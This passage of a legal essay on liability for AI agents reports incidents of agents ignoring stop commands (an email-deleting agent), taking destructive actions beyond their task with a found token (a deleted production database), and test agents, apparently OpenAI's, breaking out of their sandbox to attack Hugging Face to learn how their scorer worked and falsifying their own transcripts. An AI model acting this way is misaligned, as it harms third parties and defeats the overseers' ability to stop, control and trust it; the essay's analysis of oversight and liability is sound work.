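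The provider has most of the influence over how interruptible an agent is. It trains the model and decides how to score interrupted work and which signals count as a command to stop. Orseau and Armstrong note that the aim is to make agents interruptible only in the ways their designers specify. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a robot for customers he has never met, using market research to guess what they want. The designer sets how readily the robot defers to them, and too much deference makes the robot less useful. A provider that competes on usefulness may therefore sell agents that defer too little. Perez found that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks treats interruptibility as a design commitment. He also cites a review of 30 deployed agents, whose developers disclosed almost nothing about their stop features.

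The operator, here the catering firm's owner, decides what the agent may spend, which accounts it can use, and whether anybody will be awake to answer it. If she tells it to fill the shelves whatever happens, she makes finishing the job look more important than stopping. But the provider also affects how well she can use her power to interrupt the agent. If the agent asks her to confirm a change to booking 4471, she is more likely to make a mistake than if it tells her that the change will cancel another customer's flour.

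This creates a problem for a rule that makes operators liable only if they could have stopped their agents. Suppose the agent's next action has a 0.6 probability of earning the catering firm 10, and a 0.4 probability of earning it nothing and costing the bakery 12. The firm's owner can buy an agent she can stop or one she can't, at the same price. As before, *p* is the chance that she makes the wrong decision when the agent waits for her. The table shows the firm's average gain after paying any compensation.

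| Rule | Agent she can't stop | Agent she can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays only if she could have stopped the agent | 6 | 6 − 10.8*p* |
| The firm pays in either case | 1.2 | 6 − 10.8*p* |

Under the first rule, an owner who ever makes mistakes does better with the agent she can't stop. She collects the gains, and the bakery bears an average loss of 4.8 without compensation. Under the second rule, she prefers the agent she can stop as long as she errs less than about 44 percent of the time. So if the law is meant to encourage operators to choose interruptible agents, it should not excuse them when they choose agents they can't stop.

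Making only the provider pay would leave the owner with no financial reason to check what the agent was about to do, because she would keep the 10 from every good action and lose nothing from the bad ones. The provider can build an agent that waits for her answer, but she may still answer without reading the question.

The example assumes that the owner knows which agent is which. A large company could test agents before buying them and demand a warranty. The owner of a six-person catering firm can do neither, and because providers disclose so little, strict liability might make her pay for a defect she couldn't have found. That is a good reason to let her recover the money from the provider if the agent ignored or evaded her attempt to stop it. But it doesn't justify leaving the bakery unpaid, just as the keeper of an escaped horse doesn't avoid liability by showing that it wouldn't come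 when called.

Providers will reply, sometimes rightly, that the operator caused the resistance by giving reckless instructions or by running the agent through software that never passes on the stop command. But the provider usually has the better records, so a court could presume that the resistance came from the agent unless the provider proves otherwise, much as French courts did with exploding bottles. The case is different if the operator downloaded the model and retrained it, because she may have changed how it responds to a stop command, and the original provider may have no records of what she did.

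## An emptied inbox and a deleted database: stopping one agent in time

People can fail to stop an agent in time even when it doesn't resist. In February 2026 an agent kept deleting a researcher's email, apparently because its software didn't recognise her messages as orders to stop. In April another agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, before anyone knew they needed to stop it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

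Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps, to sort a small test inbox. After it had worked well for weeks, she gave it her real inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was too big for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction.

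At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to trash every older message that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes. By then it had removed hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably recover most of them.

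Yue could stop the agent by killing its processes, which worked but required her to reach the computer first, or by sending a chat message. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw already treated a plain "stop" as a command. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three of Yue's commands, but each works only if the message contains nothing else. By default, the software passes any other message to the model as guidance for the work in progress, so "Stop, you're deleting the wrong ones" would halt the agent only if the model followed it.

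Yue was awake, watching and an expert in the field, but she spent three minutes typing reasonable commands that did nothing. One word would apparently have been enough, so a court applying a capacity test could say that she had the power to interrupt all along. But OpenClaw's developers had chosen which words would work, and it would be odd to hold a user responsible for not using them unless somebody had told her what they were.

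Her responsibility for giving the agent access is clearer. She knowingly connected it to her real email, which she called a "rookie mistake" that came from overconfidence. She had taken some care, though, by deleting all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive. The loss fell mainly on her, so there was no obvious third party to compensate.

### PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by its founder, Jer Crane, describes what a coding agent did on Friday 24 April 2026, the day before he published it. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, and doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. According to Crane, it found that some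 credentials didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and, with a single request, deleted the volume, which held the live database.

Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, and the newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported, but too late to prevent Saturday's disruption.

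Nobody could have stopped the deletion in nine seconds, and Railway's interface for software didn't ask for confirmation. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the same delay would have left almost two days to undo the deletion. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from software too. Railway's choice of settings therefore determined how long anyone had to intervene, though Railway had neither built nor run the agent.

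Crane and Railway disagree about who gave the agent its access. Crane created the token to manage web domains, and says Railway never warned him it could also delete data. He adds that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. On either account, Crane didn't knowingly let an agent delete his live database, though his company left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

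When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession. A model's account of its earlier output is weak evidence of what caused that output, but the incident does show that written rules didn't prevent the deletion. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Like Perez, he concludes that the safeguards must be outside the model.

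### How closely people watch their agents

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked for permission before each command unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

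These two trends are compatible. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she seldom has to interrupt. If she lets the agent run, she has to catch its mistakes while it is working. Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. That is probably true of some of them, but most interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In 32 percent of cases the user wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had the help they needed.

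Asking users for permission doesn't guarantee their attention either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, much as safety drivers become less attentive when a car rarely fails. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic has since made that check the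 default on most of its plans, instead of asking the user.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't wait for them. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But neither point is likely to explain such a large gap.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a command. So it would be fairer to hold someone responsible for approving a plan than for approving the fiftieth command of the afternoon. Even then, the agent may have influenced the choice. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option, and they chose that option 86 percent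 of the time.

Most unattended runs are short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. Those figures exclude agents that work without a person in the session. By November, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explained how to build agents that run indefinitely. Firms also have a reason to remove the human from the process. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

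### What a check every 15 minutes can prevent

Suppose an agent acts every five seconds and somebody checks on it every 15 minutes, so it takes 180 actions between checks. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing irreversible harm, the chance of harm before the next check is 1 − 0.999^180, or about 16 percent. Over eight hours the agent takes 5,760 actions, and the chance of at least one harmful action rises to about 99.7 percent.

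Checking every 15 minutes doesn't reduce that 99.7 percent, because the check comes after the action and can only prevent further harm. Blocking an action before it runs, or delaying when it becomes irreversible, reduces the chance of harm.

| Arrangement over eight hours | Chance of any lasting harm | Average number of lasting harms |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 99.7% | 5.8 |
| A check every 15 minutes, with the agent halted for good once a check finds harm | 99.7% | 1.1 |
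| No checks, but software blocks 89% of harmful actions before they run | 47% | 0.6 |
| A check every 15 minutes, with every action reversible for at least 15 minutes | 0% | 0 |

If actions stay reversible for less than 15 minutes, the share of harms that a check can undo is that period divided by 15 minutes. The share is a third if the period is five minutes and one percent if it is nine seconds.

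These calculations assume that every action is equally likely to be harmful, that one harmful action doesn't make another more likely, and that whoever checks always recognises the harm. The third row also assumes that the automated check works as well on real harmful actions as it did on Anthropic's test commands.

Five seconds per action is realistic for a coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt led to about ten actions on average, which would take 50 seconds at that rate, close to the typical turn of 45 seconds. But one harmful action in 1,000 is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of its customers' agents' actions were irreversible, so one in eight irreversible actions would have to be harmful to reach that rate. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the chance of harm over eight hours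 is only about 5.6 percent. An owner might reasonably accept that risk for one night, but a provider with 100 such customers would again face a 99.7 percent chance that at least one of their agents causes harm. The provider can therefore expect an accident even though each owner can reasonably expect to avoid one, which is a reason to make the provider carry insurance.

Harmful actions also tend to come in runs. Once Yue's agent had lost her instruction, it issued one harmful command after another. If the harmful actions in the original example came in runs of ten, the chance of at least one run in eight hours would be about 44 percent instead of 99.7 percent, but each run would do more damage than a single action. Interrupting the agent is then more useful because it can cut a run short. If Yue's first command to stop had worked, it would have saved much of her email. An interruption could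 not have saved PocketOS's database, because an agent deleted it with a single request.

### Access, the task and the provider's safeguards

If nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, the law needs another reason to hold somebody responsible. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, looks for one in American tort law. Yao would have courts use the agent's logs to examine the particular step that did the harm, and ask four questions:

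- Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by being irreversible or by affecting other people?

If the harmful step was an unauthorised way of pursuing the user's goal, Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. American law generally doesn't make the client pay for harm caused by the contractor's methods, because the client controls only the result. Liability may then move to the developer or whoever deployed the agent. If the agent replaced the user's goal with a different one, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a substantial departure from work for the employee's own purposes, for which the employer isn't liable. The developer would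 then be strictly liable for a defective design.

One of Yao's examples is close to the catering firm's case. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a request for meetings doesn't authorise a five-figure payment. The developer, the supplier of the tools or the deployer may therefore be liable if the agent had no spending cap and didn't need approval before agreeing to pay.

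Yao's test would give much the same result for PocketOS, pointing towards Cursor, and perhaps Railway, rather than Crane. The agent deleted the volume, without authorisation, to finish a task Crane's company had given it, and nobody confirmed the irreversible step.

The comparison with contractors has a serious weakness. Excusing the client is usually acceptable because the victim can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent. The rule also rewards owners for paying less attention. An owner who tells her agent how to place each order looks like an employer and may be liable for what it does, but if she just tells it to keep the shelves full and leaves it unsupervised, she looks like a client and probably isn't liable.

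Yao partly answers this by treating a user's decision to put an agent in autonomous mode as a choice to give up control. A user who does so knowingly may be partly at fault. But this only applies if the user made a choice, and many Claude Code users now get automated review by default. Yao adds that the user's choice should not excuse a provider whose agent can take actions with legal consequences without further safeguards, such as limited permissions or a fresh request for confirmation.

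Granting access is a better ground for responsibility than the power to interrupt, because people usually grant access well before anything goes wrong and have time to think about it, however fast the agent later acts. This ground applies to both companies in the PocketOS case, since PocketOS left the token within the agent's reach and Railway decided how much the token could do. Railway also knew how much it could do, while Crane says he did not. The French gun case is similar, since the owners remained responsible for a weapon they had stored carelessly but never meant the boy to have. But this ground doesn't help the bakery much, because nobody had given the catering firm's agent permission to cancel other customers' reservations.

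Holding whoever set the task responsible covers the bakery's case better, though it is a weak guide to fault. Yue had forbidden the deletions, and Crane's company had asked for routine work. In both incidents the agent went wrong in how it did the task, and Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The task does show whose business the agent was serving. Assigning responsibility on that basis, much as French judges choose a custodian, would make PocketOS answerable to the rental firms, and the catering firm to the bakery, whether or not anyone could have stopped the agent in time.

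Crane's defence is that he relied on the safeguards he had been sold. He was using what he considered the best model, had written explicit safety rules, and had chosen a tool whose documentation promised guardrails against destructive commands. This is a good argument against Cursor, but not against the rental firms, which had relied on PocketOS and had no say in which coding agent it used. The firms would also have trouble claiming directly from Cursor, because their losses were purely financial. So it would make more sense for PocketOS to compensate them first and then try to recover the money from Cursor and Railway.

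Providers that replace human approval with their own checks will find it harder to resist such claims. Anthropic tells customers that its automated check catches over six times as many dangerous commands as people do, so it can hardly blame a customer for trusting the check. But it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That warning would count against a firm that let an agent work on its live database unsupervised, but much less against a firm like Crane's, whose agent was supposed to be working on a test copy.

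## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: stopping many agents

PocketOS knew within minutes that its own coding agent had deleted its database. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had to fight off hundreds of agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, discovered that the agents were its own a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

### The agents and their motive

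OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program using a particular weakness. The company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

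Many agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

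The agents copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

### Who could have stopped them, and when

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traces a security alert to the hacking tests; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | |
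| 5 July | Takes an internal server offline after finding that agents had gained control of it | |
| 7 July | Resumes the tests | |
| 11 July | | Agents start extracting data, then run their own commands |
| 13 July | | Locks the agents out |
| 16 July | | Announces the break-in, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | |
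| 19 July | Gets a new alert and begins halting the tests five and a half hours later | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacts the company | Confirms that it had already cancelled two of them |

OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but it didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only protect its own systems. The commercial AI models it first tried for its investigation refused to analyse real attack commands, so it switched to an open model running on its own machines.

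But one OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access around late May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. No independent party has tested this explanation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its investigation.

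The attack left far more time to intervene than the nine seconds PocketOS had. The agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who looked into one let the agents continue.

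OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds. This is better than a stop button alone, because the agents no longer keep running just because someone is asleep or undecided.

### What the two tests would conclude

A capacity test makes everyone who could have interrupted the agents liable. That includes OpenAI, which could have halted them, but also others who should not be defendants. The users whose leaked passwords the agents found could have cancelled those passwords. Modal, a cloud company, could have shut down a customer's application that the agents were using as a base. Hugging Face, the victim, could have fixed the flaws in its own systems. Courts normally reduce a careless victim's compensation, which is a more sensible way to take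 Hugging Face's precautions into account than making it liable.

If responsibility also requires knowing when to interrupt, OpenAI has a reasonable defence for 11 to 13 July. Its defence is weaker for 27 June, when staff had the power to stop the agents they were testing and knew that those agents were behaving strangely. But stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI started on or after 7 July. OpenAI's decision to resume testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal server therefore matters more than its decision not to stop the June run.

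The result of an exercise test depends on what counts as using the power to interrupt, as it did for the catering firm's owner. If only a halt counts, OpenAI didn't use the power between 7 and 19 July and isn't liable. If running the agents counts, OpenAI is clearly liable, since it started them, decided how long they could work and disabled some of their safeguards. The narrow version would also reward a company for not reading alerts, because staff who consider an alert and decide to let the agents continue have arguably exercised control.

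So on any sensible reading, both tests make OpenAI responsible. This was easy to settle because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator. Hugging Face had a harder problem finding out whom to hold responsible. Under the rule for escaped animals, an agent's last keeper would pay, but for a week Hugging Face didn't know who that was. OpenAI found the connection only because of an alert about something else its agents were doing inside its own systems. Hugging Face might have identified the company eventually, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

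The agents' records may also be unreliable as evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. All the cases they found were small experiments, though better forgeries would have been harder to spot. Yao's proposal to decide liability by examining the harmful step in an agent's logs only works if the agent cannot alter those logs.

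### Places to halt an agent

An agent is made up of several pieces of technology, which different parties control. Besides the model, Perez lists an orchestrator that drives it, connectors that let it call tools, and the services those connectors reach. Halting an agent can also mean cancelling its credentials (passwords and digital keys) or cutting off the hardware it runs on.

| Where to halt the agent | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a halt there |
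|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider, or anyone who holds a copy | Other copies and related models |
| Orchestrator | The operator | Agents that other people run, and software the agent has left elsewhere |
| Connectors | The operator or the tool's supplier | An agent that has another route to the outside world |
| Outside services | The company that runs each service | The agent's work on every other service |
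| Credentials | Whoever issued them | Access through credentials that nobody has cancelled |
| Hardware | The data centre or cloud company | Agents on other machines |

Perez concludes that the developer, the operator and the infrastructure company can each stop part of such a system, but none can stop all of it. OpenAI was better placed than most because it had built the model and set up the tests. Even so, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the work it knew of that used this family of models, and it found one more version running on 29 July.

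Halting an agent everywhere at once doesn't undo what it has done. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and nobody can make copied code private again. On 19 July, six days after the attack ended, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left on an internal server and used them to regain administrator access. These later agents had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

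Perez makes a similar point, that somebody must close each task an agent has already scheduled and each instruction it has already sent. If the catering firm's owner presses her stop button at five in the morning, the 140 orders remain in the wholesalers' systems. A duty to stop an agent should therefore include a duty to deal with what it has left behind. Otherwise an operator could press the button promptly, cancel none of the orders and claim to have met the legal duty.

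### One stop order for 1,200 agents

Suppose OpenAI had ordered all 1,200 agents to stop, and each had a 99.9 percent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would stop is 0.999^1200, or about 30 percent. On average, 1.2 agents would keep working. For a 95 percent chance that all of them would stop, each agent could disobey only about once in 23,000 orders. With 10,000 agents and the same 99.9 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all would stop is less than one in 20,000.

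Sending the order again helps if the failures are independent. If each remaining agent has a 0.999 chance of obeying a second order, the chance that all 1,200 have stopped rises to about 99.9 percent. But agents built on the same model may disobey for the same reason. In the extreme case, one order stops every agent 99.9 percent of the time and none the rest of the time, and repeating it makes no difference. The July agents did tend to act alike. Of the 533 active on the message board as the attack took off, more than 90 percent joined in.

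One disobedient agent may do little harm alone, but it is a bigger problem if it can pass on what the others have learned. On 9 July the agent that had started the main message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after that would have achieved little.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, apparently by accident. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know which. All eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The attack slowed, but the remaining agents kept going and copied Hugging Face's source code almost a day later. They lost access only when Hugging Face shut them out.

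Hugging Face's lockout worked on all the agents, however many there were and whether or not they obeyed orders, because they all needed access to the same systems. A single barrier that works 99 percent of the time is more likely to stop all 1,200 agents than 1,200 separate orders that each work 99.9 percent of the time. For a large group of agents, the law should therefore give more weight to who controls access than to how obedient each agent is.

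### Agents that appoint other agents

Chesterman (2026) writes in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control". In July the agents also delegated to each other. The agent that had inherited the notes sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

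The agents had conventions for interrupting one another, such as "hold" and "veto", but these worked unevenly. One agent proposed a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

Kolt asks whether an AI agent may delegate part of its job to other agents, human or artificial. Under American agency law, a person acting as an agent may appoint a sub-agent only with authority from the principal, the person the agent works for. Both may then control the sub-agent, and the agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. If a property manager appoints somebody to collect the rent, with the landlord's authority, and that person keeps the money, the manager is responsible to the landlord.

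If a court applied these rules literally to the July agents, OpenAI could argue that it had never authorised any agent to recruit others, so the recruits were acting without authority. That would be a poor excuse, because OpenAI had started every recruit itself. The legal restatement that Kolt uses avoids this result by treating computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. On that view, all 700 agents were OpenAI's tools, and it makes no difference to Hugging Face which of them gave the orders.

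Chains that run through several companies are more difficult. Suppose the catering firm's agent asks a second company's agent to find flour. That agent hires a third company's agent to search the wholesalers, and the third agent hires a fourth company's agent to make the booking. The fourth agent cancels the bakery's reservation. If each company is responsible to the one above it for the agent it supplied, the bakery recovers €20,000 from the catering firm, which claims the money from the second company, and so on down to the company whose agent cancelled the reservation.

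Some of those claims will fail because a company is bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of success, the average costs are as follows.

| Company | Average share of the €20,000 |
|---|---|
| Catering firm | €4,000 |
| Second company | €3,200 |
| Third company | €2,560 |
| Fourth company, whose agent cancelled the flour | €10,240 |

The fourth company was best able to prevent the loss but bears only about half of it. If the chain had ten claims instead of three, the last company would bear about 11 percent.

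Companies should therefore keep a record of every handover, and a company whose agent hires an agent that cannot be identified should bear the loss itself. That would give it a reason to reject unidentified agents beforehand. The power to interrupt would be a worse basis for dividing the losses, because each company can stop its own agent but may not know that agents further down the chain exist, let alone be able to stop them.

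### Strict liability for ultrahazardous activity

The American lawyer Keith Porcaro favours strict liability for ultrahazardous activity, which would make the power to interrupt largely irrelevant. The classic example of such activity is blasting with explosives. To decide which activities qualify, American courts have traditionally considered how likely and how severe the harm is, whether care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

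Testing AI agents' hacking abilities with safeguards disabled is a plausible candidate. Few companies do it, the potential damage is large, and the people at risk have no say in it. If the rule applied, Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI ran the test and that the test caused the damage, not that OpenAI was careless on 27 June or 7 July.

Strict liability also affects how much of an activity a company does. Suppose each extra batch of agents gives a company information worth €50,000 but, despite all reasonable care, causes other people an average of €80,000 in damage. The company runs the batch under fault liability because it owes nothing if it was careful, but not under strict liability, where it would lose €30,000 on average. A court that asks whether somebody should have pressed a stop button is unlikely to consider whether the company should have run so many agents.

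The modern American restatement of the doctrine covers activities that threaten physical harm, but Hugging Face lost passwords, private code and working time. A court would have to extend the rule or find some physical damage.

Courts are also reluctant to apply the doctrine where ordinary care would have been enough. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for a leak from a railway tank car, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with the carelessness. OpenAI could make the same argument, since it found that the agents' tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. But that finding would also help a claimant suing for negligence. OpenAI might answer that a test of maximum ability has to leave out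 such safeguards, but it could still have isolated the test better.

Strict liability might also discourage testing that makes AI safer. OpenAI runs these tests to discover what a model can do before releasing it, and a company that had to pay for every accident in testing might test less. This is a serious problem if the law is strict about tests but lenient about released products, because a company could then save money by letting customers discover the dangers. If the same rule also covers dangerous uses after release, the problem is much less serious, because the company has a financial reason to test well and in better isolation.

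The rule would not help the bakery in either case. Buying catering supplies is an ordinary activity, and no court is likely to call it ultrahazardous because software does the buying. Even for hacking tests, a court would have to decide who is carrying on the activity when a customer rents a provider's model and runs the test itself. The customer resembles the person who sets off the explosion in blasting, which suggests that the customer is carrying on the activity. But there is a good case for making the provider liable too if it agreed to remove the safeguards.

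## Lenders and toxic waste: liability for power that was not used

Whether an operator will pay for a means of stopping its agent depends on the liability rule, which determines who bears the loss without one. Suppose an agent causes other people an average of €2,000 of harm a year. A working stop, including the alarm and the staff time needed to use it, costs €300 a year and cuts the harm to €600. The stop is well worth having because it prevents €1,400 of harm for €300.

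| Who is liable | Operator's yearly cost without a stop | Operator's yearly cost with a stop | Harm that victims end up bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only operators able to interrupt their agents | €0 | €900 | €2,000 |
| Every operator (strict liability) | €2,000 | €900 | €0 |
| Operators who fail to have a stop or to use it reasonably | €2,000 | €300 | €600 |

Under the first rule, a capacity test, an operator who buys a stop also takes on liability for the remaining €600 of harm, so she is better off without one. Making stops cheaper wouldn't solve this, because even a free one would leave her liable for €600 a year. Under strict liability she pays for the harm either way, so she buys any stop that costs less than the harm it prevents.

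A duty to have and use a stop also gives her a reason to buy one, but the victims bear the €600 that remains. It relies on courts to judge which stops are worth having, too. If a court demanded one that cost €1,500, she would buy it to avoid owing €2,000, although it would prevent only €1,400 of harm. (She would refuse if the court made her pay only for the harm that the stop would have prevented.)

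On these figures the capacity test is the worst of the three rules. But the example assumes that the operator starts without the power to intervene and has to buy it. Some people already have that power because it comes with their business. American banks had it over borrowers who handled toxic waste, and for six years many banks believed that a capacity test applied to them.

### The Swainsboro Print Works

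Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a contaminated site must pay to clean it up even if they were not at fault, and any one of them may have to pay the whole bill. The law exempts a lender that holds a site as security for a loan and doesn't participate in managing the site. At first the law did not define participation.

The Swainsboro Print Works printed cloth in Georgia. In 1976 a finance company called Fleet Factors began advancing it money against its customers' unpaid bills, with the plant, stock and equipment as security. The printer filed for bankruptcy protection in 1979 and stopped work in 1981. Fleet then hired one contractor to auction the equipment and let another salvage what was left. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected the site in 1984 and found about 700 rusty, leaking drums of dyes and chemicals and 44 truckloads of asbestos,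 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *Fleet Factors Corp., Petitioner v. The United States of America*. The clean-up cost about $375,000, and the government sued Fleet to recover it.

In 1990 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, refused to end the case in Fleet's favour before trial. It reasoned that a lender could be liable if it took part in a borrower's financial management "to a degree indicating a capacity to influence" how the borrower treated hazardous waste, even if the lender had made no decision about the waste. According to Erdevig's *Lenders and environmental policies*, the judges expected this to lead lenders to investigate a borrower's waste systems before lending and to insist on proper treatment as a condition of further credit.

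Other judges expected the opposite. A federal court in Pennsylvania had warned in 1989 that a low threshold for liability would encourage lenders to abandon borrowers in financial trouble. Later in 1990 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled in favour of a public port that had helped to finance a lead recycling plant. The port had rights over the plant but had never used them, and the court applied an exercise test, holding that only using those rights could amount to participating in management.

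### How far the ruling went

Fogarty (1991), in *The Legal Case Against Lender Liability*, pointed out that under the Eleventh Circuit's test, a lender's unused power over the waste counted against it only if the lender had first involved itself in the borrower's affairs. A bank that merely held a mortgage was not at risk. Fogarty was an EPA lawyer, but academic work supports his view that the danger was smaller than lenders feared. Strasser and Rodosevich (1993), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees in CERCLA Liability*, surveyed many kinds of Superfund cases and found that an unused power to control a business typically did not make anyone liable.

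Fleet eventually lost, but on different grounds. The trial judge's final decision, *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (Bowen, 1993), held that the law protected Fleet while it paid a skeleton crew at the closed plant and approved shipments of cloth, but that Fleet was liable because of what its two contractors had done on the site, which included handling hazardous substances. An exercise test would have produced the same result.

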